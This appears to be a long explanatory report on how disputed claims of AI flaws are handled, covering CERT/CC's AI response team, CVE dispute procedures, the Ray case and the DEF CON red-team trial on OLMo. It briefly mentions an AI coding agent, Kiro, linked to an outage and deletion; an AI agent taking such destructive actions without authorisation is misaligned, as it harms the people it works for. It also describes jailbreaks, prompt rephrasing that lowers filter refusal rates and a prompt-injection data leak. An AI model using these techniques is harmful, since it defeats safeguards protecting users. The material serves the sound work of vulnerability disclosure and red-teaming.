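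Its members include system administrators, network engineers, machine-learning practitioners and threat researchers, under a leader who can explain technical matters to the people affected. The team also calls in specialists from the university and its partners. It has no regular roles for doctors, lawyers or experts on discrimination. That is reasonable for a security team, but it would be a serious gap in a body that heard claims like the one about TruDi, the surgical navigation system.

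Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reported the team's early lessons, which Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented at a security conference in 2024. They had found weaknesses throughout AI systems, not just in the models. For example, the low-level code that runs on graphics processors can leak sensitive data from memory. They also found that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose faults, and that tools for finding weaknesses were not yet good enough. McIlvenny estimated that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

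McIlvenny and Touhill's first lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". This is true of flaws that leak memory, and it is a useful correction to the view that AI needs entirely new institutions. But it doesn't cover a model that harms someone without an attacker. McIlvenny and Touhill also listed questions they could not answer, including what standard of care applies to people who build or use AI systems. Without such a standard, a response team can often establish what a system did but will struggle to say whether the developer should have prevented it.

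By 2026 the team had more sources of cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the FLARE-AI reporting form can now send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review each report and, if they think it warrants the effort, contact the model's developers and the companies that have built the model into their products.

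The main benefit of a coordinator is that it can check whether other companies' models have the same problem. McIlvenny points out that a person who finds a problem in one model is not checking whether a dozen others share it. A coordinator can send the report to competitors, which developers seem not to do themselves. The competitors' answers also help to settle disputes. If one developer insists that a prompt has no effect and four others confirm that it works on similar models, the denial becomes harder to believe, though it could still be true.

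Many companies are not ready to take part. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16 per cent of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44 per cent had policies that did not mention AI, and 39 per cent either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. A coordinator would first have to argue with most of these vendors about whether they should handle the report at all. Calling a report out of scope lets a vendor avoid saying whether the claim is true.

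### Who else shares reports about AI

Several other bodies pass information about AI problems between organisations, or plan to. None of them has the power to decide a disputed claim.

| Body | Who takes part | What they share | Role in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | Outside reporters and AI developers | Known flaws and what developers have done about them | Could show that a developer had not acted |
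| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Members could privately confirm a report |
| AI information-sharing centre (US plan) | Government and operators of critical infrastructure | Threats to the security of AI systems | Could warn operators about a possible problem |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Alerts about serious incidents | Signatories decide what to report |

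The proposal closest to CERT/CC is the Disclosure Coordination Center, from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025). In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that people who find a flaw either email the developer and never hear back, or shame the company on social media. The centre would give them a third option by keeping a public record of flaws and of developers' efforts to fix them. Ruth Appel, who co-led the paper with Longpre, adds that models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so one report may concern many companies.

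A public record would make it harder for a developer to ignore a report, but somebody would have to decide when a flaw is "known". If the centre listed every report, it would have the same problem as the incident databases, where nearly everything is alleged. If it listed only the flaws that developers had confirmed, developers could keep a flaw off the list by denying it, which is the kind of veto that CERT/CC took away from suppliers in 2000. CERT/CC's practice of publishing its own assessment next to the company's reply would avoid both problems, if the centre had staff who could assess the claims. The team was discussing a pilot with possible partners in April 2025.

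The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information. This is sensible, because the engineers of the next model will learn the most from a new attack on an existing one. But the agreement offers little to an outsider with a disputed claim, who may never learn that a rival company has confirmed the problem.

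FIRST faced a similar worry in the 1990s. By September 1996 commercial teams were its largest group, at 39 per cent of members, and a task force feared that competition and confidentiality agreements would keep them from cooperating. Slayton and Clarke think the concern faded as people moved between universities, government and business and took their contacts with them. AI companies may be just as good at sharing information about attacks that threaten all of them, but they have much less reason to tell each other about customers who say a product hurt them.

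In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI version of the information-sharing centres through which banks, power companies and other industries exchange warnings about attacks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that would probably gain from such a centre, supports the plan in its post *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* and wants AI vulnerabilities to go through the CVE Program. Carnegie Mellon University mentions more recent federal calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, as part of better coordination in finding, validating and fixing vulnerabilities. Validating means checking that a reported weakness is real, so the clearinghouse could come closer to ruling on claims than anything in the table, though it would deal only with security.

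On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A bigger problem for disputed claims, which also affects legal duties to report, is that a company that denies an incident will see nothing to share.

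### When a fix is not what the victim wants

Finders and suppliers usually both want the weakness fixed. They disagree mainly about how serious it is and how long the repair should take, and a coordinator can help with that. But someone who has already been harmed may want compensation, an apology or a public admission. The company's lawyers will resist all three, because an admission to a coordinator could be used as evidence in court.

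Publication works as a substitute for a ruling only if somebody can check the claim afterwards. If the patient in Texas who is suing over TruDi had gone to a coordinator run like CERT/CC, it would have passed her claim to the manufacturer, waited 45 days and published her account with the company's denial. The AI Incident Database already has roughly the same material. The coordinator could not have obtained the surgical records, and readers of its note could not have tested whether the software misled the surgeon in 2023.

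The threat of publication also loses its force after the story is out. Once the Financial Times had reported the Kiro outage, a coordinator would have had nothing left to threaten Amazon with. The threat works best on a company with a reputation to lose and a problem that isn't public yet, and works badly on a small, little-known developer that may not care.

Even so, parts of the procedure would help with harm claims. A fixed publication date stops a company from ending a case by not answering. Showing the company a draft catches mistakes, and publishing the company's reply gives it a hearing, which the incident databases do not guarantee. A coordinator can also ask other companies that use the same model whether they have seen the same problem, which an injured person can't easily do.

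The forty-five-day timetable would have to be shorter, however, because some companies don't keep their logs that long. A coordinator for AI incidents should ask the company on the first day to preserve its logs, and give it perhaps two weeks to reply. The coordinator should also remove medical details and bystanders' names before sharing or publishing anything.

A company could still refuse to keep the logs or to share them. The coordinator could publish that refusal, and some companies would comply to avoid the embarrassment. If a company still refused, the coordinator would need help from a court or a regulator.

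## How the CVE Program decides disputed vulnerabilities

Unlike CERT/CC, the CVE Program, which runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, hears appeals. It has a written definition of a vulnerability, several levels of authority, and a DISPUTED tag for records still contested after appeals end.

The CVE Program decides only whether a claimed weakness gets a CVE record and what the record contains. Nobody has to repair anything or pay damages as a result. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a security company, told the program's July forum that it exists to solve a naming problem. But in *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg points out that every new record for curl sets off checks and updates in security teams all over the world, and that the curl project never sees how much work this takes.

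### The supplier usually goes first

runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), an article by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, puts the number of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) at nearly 500. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number, and that is often the supplier. The company that made the product is therefore commonly the first judge of whether the product is faulty.

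This arrangement makes sense because the supplier knows the code and can check a claim faster than anyone else, and because making one organization responsible for each product prevents duplicate numbers. Suppliers also like the control. Stenberg describes the result for curl as "No more bogus CVEs", writing that the project has decided which of its problems get a number since it became a CNA.

If the weakness is already public, the supplier has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or says nothing, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If so, the Root must have another CNA assign the number.

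If the weakness is not yet public, the outcome depends on why the supplier refuses to issue a number. If the supplier admits the weakness, another CNA with a suitable scope can still issue one. If the supplier denies that the weakness exists, the person asking for the number has to open a formal dispute. This makes some sense, since nobody disputes a weakness that the supplier admits, but it also gives a supplier that dislikes publicity a reason to deny a real one.

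A supplier can lose its first chance if it makes reporters accept terms that restrict the steps needed to get a record published. This could affect AI companies that accept reports only through a bounty platform with confidentiality conditions.

Some suppliers don't get to go first because they aren't CNAs. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs much of the program, acts as a CNA of last resort for their products. It prefers the supplier to request the number, but will accept a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The finder must identify what is affected, categorise the weakness and state a good-faith belief that the claim is valid. MITRE then checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical". The CVE Board's minutes of 29 October 2025 describe the whole list as "attestation based", meaning that a record shows someone vouched for a claim, but not necessarily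 that anyone tested it.

MITRE sees more disputes after publication than before it. A supplier that objects to a published record must first take the objection to whoever issued it. VulDB, the CNA that issued numbers for claimed weaknesses in Kamailio, handles disputes only about its own entries (VulDB, 2025). It publicly quotes or paraphrases the objection, and it revokes an entry that is entirely wrong. The organisation that had accepted the claim was therefore the first to judge the Kamailio developers' complaint.

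### The tests a claim has to pass

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and is broader because a product can violate a policy that nobody wrote down. A bug that doesn't affect security meets neither part.

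The CVE Program's rules give more weight to a supplier's admission of a vulnerability than to its denial. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but the rules include no matching provision for when the supplier decides that it has none. This is sensible because a company seldom invents faults in its own products but often has reason to overlook them.

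Default settings cause many of the disputes. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or behaves in a surprising, poorly documented way. They may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. If an authorised user changes a setting and the documentation explains what the change does, CNAs should not treat the result as a vulnerability.

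The standard of proof is low. A CNA should assign a number if it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability that is or will be public, and it decides what counts as reasonable. If it still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign the number anyway, so that people have a name for what they are arguing about.

### Filters, jailbreaks and agents

One of the rules has large consequences for AI, although it doesn't mention AI. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. People expect antivirus software, for example, to miss some malicious files, and a new CVE number for every missed file would make the list useless.

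The filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions are imperfect detectors too. If someone rephrases a forbidden request and the filter misses it, the rule suggests that this is not a vulnerability. The case would be different if adding a single character switched the filter off for every request, because that would look like a fault in the implementation.

Even then, the reporter would have to show a security impact. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has broken its developer's rules, but it has not given the user access to anyone's data or taken a service offline. The reporter could argue that the developer's safety rules are implicitly a security policy, and the developer could answer that they are rules about content. Both readings are defensible, and the supplier's own view may decide the matter, because other CNAs should accept its admission of a vulnerability.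 One company could therefore issue a CVE number for a jailbreak and a competitor could refuse one for the same behaviour without either breaking the program's rules.

Prompt injection fits much better. In the EchoLeak case, the filter's failure to catch the malicious email is excusable under the rule about detectors, but the leak of confidential data still counts as a vulnerability.

The Kiro outage would almost certainly not qualify as a vulnerability, because nobody exploited anything. Amazon's point about the engineer's permissions would be a strong defence here, because a permission that an authorised user has changed is normally not a vulnerability in the tool, though it is a weak defence against the charge that AI contributed. The CVE list usually excludes faults in unreleased models too.

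The program has said fairly little about AI directly. Its rules forbid CNAs to grant or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology involved, and they name artificial intelligence as an example. In June 2025 the program's AI working group was collecting existing AI-related records and writing a playbook on when to assign numbers, according to the CVE Board's minutes. By October it had a draft, which the Board discussed. The draft covered prompt injection and model files that run hidden code when a program loads them. The group stressed that more problems arise in the applications built on AI models than in the models themselves. Board members asked for more precise guidance on how to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

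The number of CVE numbers assigned also depends on where the fault lies. Products that share the same vulnerable code get one CVE number between them, while products with separate faults get one each. If fifty companies build assistants on one model and each gives the model too much access to email, there should probably be fifty CVE numbers. If the model itself is at fault, there should probably be one, though it is unclear whether a model's weights, the values that training produces, count as code.

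These boundaries can move. Under the rules, changing attitudes can create new types of vulnerability, as happened when people stopped tolerating protocols that send data unencrypted. If people come to agree that something merely "Vulnerability-like" should count as a vulnerability, the program has to consider changing its rules. Jailbreaks may well come to count, particularly once models control things more valuable than a chat window.

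### How an appeal climbs

The CVE Board oversees the program. Below it are the Top-Level Roots, each of which manages its own hierarchy of Roots and CNAs, according to the CVE Program. MITRE runs one of these hierarchies and the US agency CISA runs another.

The CVE Program's September 2022 dispute policy allows anyone with a valid point of view to object to a record, including people with no connection to the product (CVE Program, 2022). The objector sends written reasons, with evidence such as engineering findings, to the CNA responsible for the record. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the objection and then five to decide, though it can ask for more time. If the extension runs past 15 business days, the objector may take the dispute to the Root.

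If the CNA accepts the objection, it changes the record. If it doesn't, or if the objector dislikes the change, the case goes to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, which follow the same steps. Red Hat, a software company that acts as a Root, refers people who disagree with its decisions to MITRE. If Red Hat assigns a CVE number as a result of an appeal, it must document the dispute in the record.

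The Council of Roots is the highest level and can take a case after the Top-Level Root has decided it. If the Council declines, the Top-Level Root's decision is final. The policy's drafters expected the Council to hear very few cases.

A CNA can also refuse to change a record even after an objection to it is found valid. In that case, once all appeals are exhausted, a CNA of last resort adds the DISPUTED tag and explains why the objection is valid. Some records carry the tag from the start, usually because the parties agree that a bug exists but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Under the policy, a patch doesn't settle that question, so a supplier can fix a bug without conceding that it is a vulnerability.

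The program replaced this text in 2025, so the deadlines above are those of the first version. Version 2.0 took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025). In February the drafters had been concentrating on disputes over the rule about reasonable evidence (CVE Program, 2025). In April the draft went back to them after one Board member made substantive comments (CVE Program, 2025). The final revision came with three new glossary terms. It did not end the argument about records that stay disputed permanently, which the Board took up again three months later.

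MITRE provides the program's secretariat, runs a Top-Level Root and issues CVE numbers as a last resort. This puts it in an awkward position, because a supplier that objects to a number MITRE issued may have to complain to MITRE. Different staff may issue numbers and handle complaints, but an outsider who loses a dispute will doubt that the two jobs are separate.

### Two disputes with opposite results

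Stenberg's account of curl's first dispute as a CNA describes the appeal process from the supplier's side. When a program connects to a secure website, it checks a certificate that proves the site's identity. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers names such as shop.example.com. A bug made some versions of curl also accept it for ".example.com", with nothing before the dot, which the specification doesn't allow.

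That name is invalid in the internet's address system. An attacker could exploit the bug only if the victim's computer had an address for the name anyway, perhaps because someone had edited a local file, and if the attacker had a server with a matching wildcard certificate. The curl team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025, then discussed whether it deserved a CVE number. They decided it was "lower than LOW", their internal grade for risks so small that a public warning would waste more effort than it saved.

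The reporter disagreed and appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026. Stenberg replied with the team's reasons and a link to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after first contacting curl, MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability and called its decision final.

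The result seems right, since someone who can already edit the victim's address file has easier ways to do harm. But in its letter, MITRE quotes curl's explanation that the bug needs a local attacker with privileges and agrees with it without adding reasons of its own. The definition of a vulnerability contains no minimum level of risk, and MITRE says disputes are common with CNAs that apply a "bug bar", assigning CVE numbers only to problems above a certain level of risk. MITRE does not explain in the letter whether CNAs are allowed to apply such a bar.

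The CVE Board's minutes of 7 January 2026 describe a contrasting case, without naming anyone. A researcher reported a problem to a supplier that was also a CNA, and the supplier did not at first regard it as a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher and filed a dispute with MITRE, which put the two organisations in touch. The supplier's side asked for more time to review the problem with the researcher and the software's maintainer. The second CNA eventually published the record. It is unclear whether the supplier had changed its mind by then.

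The two cases show that a first refusal need not be final, and that it helps to have help from others. The researcher in the second case had the support of an organisation that knew the rules and could publish the record itself, while curl's critic seems to have appealed alone. Two cases are too few to show whether appeals favour suppliers.

Board members also found that people had misunderstood the 72-hour limit. They explained that it starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. The August rules are stricter when a supplier has refused to number a public weakness. The Root must then have the number assigned within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, and must reach its own decision in that time. Roots probably won't always meet this deadline in contested cases, given that curl waited 134 days.

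### How often records end up disputed

Beardsley counted disputed and rejected records by searching the public history of the list on 7 January 2026. The years in the table are those in the CVE numbers. The last two columns are calculated from his counts, and the disputed records in them are those that still had the disputed tag or had been rejected after getting it.

| Year | All records | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Disputed share of all records | Rejected share of disputed records |
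|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 0.46% | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 0.48% | 44% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 0.34% | 13% |

Over the three years, fewer than one record in 200 was disputed, and a quarter of the disputed records were later rejected. That fraction depends heavily on 2024, which had 82 rejections, compared with 17 and 18 in the years on either side. runZero's article doesn't explain the jump, which could have come from a single CNA withdrawing a batch of bad entries.

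Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because more than 99 per cent of records are sound, or because the process is so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. The dispute counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. According to a critical report covered by SecurityBrief, many maintainers would rather fix a reported bug than spend time contesting the record, which supports the second explanation.

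These counts also leave out the disputes that matter most to a rejected reporter. The curl dispute, for example, produced no record to count. Objections that ended with a corrected entry and no tag are missing too. The 2025 records were the newest when Beardsley looked, and some will have been disputed since. Above all, a rejection or a surviving tag shows only whether a CNA withdrew the record, not who was right.

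Nobody can say how long a typical appeal takes or how often it succeeds, and better figures would have to come from the program. In June 2023 the Board made a note to collect MITRE's data on disputes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2023). In January 2026 its members were still complaining that cases ran through email threads across several organisations, which made their status and history hard to track.

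### Ray, the disputed record that attackers used

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many computers. Its main developer is the company Anyscale. In 2023, security researchers reported that anyone who could reach Ray's job-submission interface over a network could use it to run code without a password. The CVE Program lists the problem as CVE-2023-48022.

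Anyscale disputed the CVE record, arguing that Ray is meant to run code that people send it and that the company had told users in the documentation to keep Ray inside a controlled network. The record stayed on the list with the DISPUTED tag.

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers left open to the internet, stealing passwords and keys and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay and blamed the tag for part of the damage, because some scanning tools skipped disputed records and so never warned the servers' owners. Oligo sells security software and had a commercial interest in the story, but its point about scanners is serious.

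The attacks proved that the danger was real, but they did not quite prove Anyscale wrong, since people who use software against its maker's advice can be attacked even if the software has no flaw. Under the present rules, the researchers could cite a provision that a default allowing direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability. Anyscale could cite another that may excuse a default if it is well documented and widely known, although the victims evidently did not know about this one or did not take it seriously. Nobody has to resolve this conflict, because the program does not apply new rules to old records.

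Another rule could discourage suppliers from changing a disputed default. Under this rule, if a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed. A company in Anyscale's position that starts requiring a password may therefore appear to have conceded the dispute, unless it calls the change an improvement.

### An honest record or a failure to decide

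In December 2017, a participant on the CVE Board's mailing list wrote that disagreements about whether something is a vulnerability were among the hardest to resolve (CVE Program, 2017). At a Board meeting in October 2025, some people wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions about permanently disputed records. Others thought it more valuable to publish both views and let users decide based on how they run the software.

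The Ray case is a good argument for publishing both views. The risk from the missing password depends on whether a particular server is reachable from outside, which its owner can check but a panel can't. Rejecting the record would have removed a public warning about something attackers were using, but accepting it without comment would have sent people who had followed the documentation looking for a patch they didn't need.

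The same approach works poorly when the disagreement has a checkable answer. If a reporter claims that a function in dnsmasq can be made to crash and the maintainers say it can't, somebody should run the code. The mailing-list thread with Johansson shows that Art Manion, a Board member, asked VulDB to mark its dnsmasq records as disputed. That was a reasonable first step, but the withdrawal that followed was more useful to anyone who runs dnsmasq. If such a record stays disputed for years, thousands of users have to check the claim themselves, and most of them are less able to do so than the CNA.

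The "disputed" tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. The tag doesn't show whether someone is still investigating, the evidence has run out, or the parties define a vulnerability differently. The written explanation that must accompany the tag can show which of these applies, and program members have to display it. Makers of scanning tools who are not members don't have to, and a tool that reduces the explanation to a yes or no omits the reason for the dispute.

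Board members have discussed using separate markers for whether a claim has been validated and whether it is disputed. That would help, because a record can be both confirmed and disputed. In Ray's case, everyone agreed about what the software did, but the record was still disputed. A documented attack should also reopen a disputed record automatically. Neither change would need a large staff. Beardsley thinks one person could study a year's disputed records in a few days, and in October 2025 the Board asked its strategic planning group to list all open disputed records.

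## Panels that rule on flaws in AI models

The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, and a chatbot that invents court cases without leaking data will usually fall outside it. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which a report succeeds if a model's behaviour contradicts its developer's published description. Outside experts rule when the developer and the reporter disagree. That August, the organisers of the DEF CON event tested part of the process on a real model.

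A 2019 case shows why a different standard might help. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus software, which used machine learning to detect them. CERT/CC published a note about the problem, but the problem never got a CVE number. All such detectors miss some files, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this was a vulnerability. If Cylance had published the share of malicious files it expected its software to miss, a panel could have checked whether the trick pushed the real share well above that.

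### The developer's description as the standard

The proposal relies on an extended model card with two parts. The first, intent, states the system's purpose and as many measurable targets as the developer can give. A company selling a malware detector might commit to flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of harmless files and missing no more than 10 per cent of malicious ones. The second part, scope, mainly lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. The card has to cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, because a filter may block hate speech that the model produces.

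A report then goes through these steps:

1. The reporter submits one or more inputs with the outputs they produced, and explains which part of the card the outputs contradict.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, and can reject the report on technical grounds if they don't.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and contradicts its stated intent. If not, it rejects the report.
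4. If the examples point the right way but are too few or unrepresentative, the developer can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds.
5. After any rejection, the reporter can appeal to the panel.
6. If the developer relied on statistics, the panel can ask to see its data. The panel and the developer then decide together whether the reporter may see the data too.

If the panel sides with the reporter, it recognises the flaw and the developer is supposed to start fixing it. The examples go into a permanent test that someone reruns on later versions of the model, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

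Confidential review lets a company show a panel good evidence that a complaint is wrong when publishing it would expose trade secrets or users' conversations. But the reporter can then lose because of evidence he never sees and can't answer. A panel could reduce this problem by telling him how many outputs it examined, how they were chosen and how many were bad. It should also choose the sample itself, because a developer could select outputs that favor its side.

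Even a detailed card leaves room for argument. If a company states that its image generator matches the demographics of a profession, any small deviation technically violates the card. Cattell and colleagues would let a panel decline to recognise a deviation within industry norms, which is sensible but gives the panel a good deal of discretion. They also concede that two aims in one card can conflict. For example, a moderation system may be unable to both treat political groups equally and enforce its other rules if one group breaks those rules far more often.

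These panels rule on how a system tends to behave. A panel could test whether Kiro usually asks for authorisation, but not whether it asked before the December deletion.

### Stopping developers from excluding everything

The developer writes the card, which is an obvious weakness, because a company can promise very little or exclude every use that might go wrong. Sometimes this is honest. For example, Mistral published a sparse card for a base model that it expected other companies to adapt and build into their products, and few of the resulting faults would be Mistral's to fix. But a company that sells a finished chatbot to the public could use the same wording to avoid complaints.

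Many model cards don't exclude any uses. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) complained that developers publish safety scores without saying what the model is for. They argued that if a use exists only in the user's mind, there is "nothing to report against". Under the proposal's definition, a model with no stated purpose can't have a flaw.

Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause for uses missing from the card. The developer sets a threshold, such as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and every three or six months reviews how people use the model. Once a use passes the threshold, the developer has to add it to the card and accept reports about it. If a report about an unlisted use arrives first, the panel decides whether the use is common and how severe and widespread the harm is, and asks the developer about technical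 constraints. It can then recommend treating the problem as a flaw, suggest a change to the card or advise temporary protections. It can also decide that the problem deserves public disclosure even though it is out of scope.

The proposal leaves the threshold blank, but the number chosen would affect which flaws are reportable. Suppose a card limits a chatbot to office documents, but 8 per cent of users ask it about medicines. A wrong dose would be reportable with a threshold of 5 per cent but not 10 per cent. Percentages also work badly for very popular products, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. A fixed number of users would be a better threshold for dangerous uses.

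The developer also holds the usage figures and would at first decide which uses are common, but it could avoid finding out. Cattell and colleagues suggest an independent body or a coalition of developers might take over this job later. Until then, a panel would need the right to demand usage figures, or at least to accept a decent outside survey instead.

### Two days in Las Vegas

The trial was Generative Red Team 2, held in August 2024 by AI Village, a volunteer group that runs AI events at DEF CON. Participants tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with its filter, WildGuard. The organisers had three months to prepare. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports, and according to McGregor and colleagues the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a later publication by the conference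 and the University of Chicago, gives the total as $7,850, shared among 48 people, or about one participant in ten.

Ai2 and its partners made the card easy to challenge by including "intentionally lofty and unachievable" claims about OLMo, such as that it supported all common uses of a language model. Someone reporting a flaw earned a bounty by showing that the card needed to change.

AI Village's *Rubric* set out three tests: significance, consistency and evidence. Judges assessed significance by asking whether the report showed a violation of the card, and graded it as low, a concern or a violation. They assessed consistency by asking whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour. They assessed evidence by looking at how the reporter had chosen and processed the examples, and whether there were enough of them. The ideal report showed a violation, had sound evidence and concerned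 something nobody had tested.

McGregor and colleagues later described consistency as a test of whether the behaviour violated the documentation, though the rubric puts that test under significance. The difference is small, but a participant deciding what to prove would have wanted to know which version the judges used.

The consistency test also made it harder to challenge published results. OLMo's card cited HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes some requests for malware. A claim that OLMo readily wrote malware contradicted that evaluation, so it had to meet a higher standard of proof than a report about a type of cybercrime that hadn't been tested. Asking for more evidence against an existing test is normally right, but the organisers later concluded that some of the evaluations behind the card were themselves faulty and could give false assurance. They made the evaluations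 the target of the next event, which was announced in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*.

### Why the rules changed overnight

The judges rejected most reports at the first stage of review, which took the least work. Most participants came from computer security, where one working attack proves a vulnerability, and they submitted one prompt that got past the filter, but the judges wanted evidence of a pattern.

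After half a day, they raised the prize for a report showing a need to change the card from $50 to $500, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They also added a lower tier that paid $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges re-reviewed every report received so far and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then stopped paying the $50 prize for jailbreaks, which participants could produce in large numbers, though a systematic jailbreak could still earn $500.

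One participant, Farley, describes in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* how he arrived with experience of reporting web vulnerabilities but little knowledge of AI. His early reports were jailbreaks. The judges asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and compare its failure rate with the one he observed. He went to their table to ask what a model card was. By the end of the first day, he had filed six reports and won four of the small prizes.

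He and the judges disagreed about whether his kind of report was eligible. McGregor and colleagues write that he was frustrated when the judges refused single prompts, benefited when they introduced the $50 tier, and was frustrated again when they excluded jailbreaks from it. The judges had a good reason for the exclusion and applied it only to new reports, but he had built his work around a category they removed while he was still competing. He eventually won two $500 prizes, seven $50 prizes and a $1,000 award for the best body of work, a total of $2,350.

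McGregor and colleagues believe Farley would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. This is plausible and fits his account of learning new testing software on the second day, but it is one person's experience. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers design flaw reporting to find systematic violations of the model card while giving some recognition to isolated examples, with limits so that the process doesn't become too permissive.

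Farley's first attempt at the larger prize also shows why a panel may ask for more data than a reporter expects. He ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and the judges asked for more. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between them, *n* answers, with *m* per prompt, are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, his 500 answers would be worth about 38, and with a correlation of 1, only 20. New prompts would have given the judges much more information than further repetitions.

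His finding did change the card, which now warned that one way of altering prompts could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 per cent to between 66 and 72 per cent. The original figure may still have been right for ordinary wording. The ruling added a condition under which it did not hold, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the filter than a finding that the card was false.

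### The bill that did not exist

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he explains that he too began with a jailbreak, but a conversation with an organiser persuaded him to attack the model card instead. The card didn't mention legal advice, and he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research.

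He posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise laws that he had made up. One was a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", supposedly relevant to food trucks. OLMo supplied a bill number and described the bill's contents. He wrote eight such prompts and filed a report with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more.

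The judges accepted the report and changed the card to warn that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and that its answers were no replacement for a qualified professional. This was the trial's clearest success. The report dealt with a harm that had already occurred elsewhere, it did not involve an attacker, and the CVE Program would almost certainly have rejected it.

The case also exposes problems with using the card as the standard. Ai2 had other documentation that already disclaimed legal advice, but participants had not seen it. A less cooperative developer could have produced that document on appeal and argued that the behaviour had always been out of scope. A panel should therefore count only the limits that a developer showed users before the report arrived.

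The second problem is that the judges only added a warning to the model card, which did not stop OLMo from summarising imaginary laws. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes such harm much less likely among responsible users, and that may be true of users who read model cards. But the warning also narrowed what OLMo's developer had to answer for, so someone who filed the same report the next day would probably have had it rejected. The common-use clause is meant to prevent this, since asking a chatbot about the law is surely common, but the trial did not use the clause.

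### The missing independent panel

AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle disputes, with an adjudication team "acting as the root", like the organisations that hear CVE appeals. It had also promised to publish every report and appeal. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* already described a more modest plan, in which a vendor panel judges first and appeals go to the event's organisers.

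In the end, the people responsible for OLMo's safety programme made the decisions. They were staff from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions and helped them improve their reports, which is valuable but leaves the decision with the developer. McGregor and colleagues describe no case in which an outside panel heard an appeal or overruled the judges.

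The trial was therefore a good test of the first four steps of the proposal. It showed that a developer can judge reports against a card, that people new to the method can learn it in a weekend, and that many of them need someone to talk to while learning. It provided almost no evidence about the appeal, the part that matters most when a developer denies a claim. Ai2 had invited people to prove it wrong and paid them when they did, whereas a company facing a lawsuit would write a more cautious card and have much more to lose by accepting a report.

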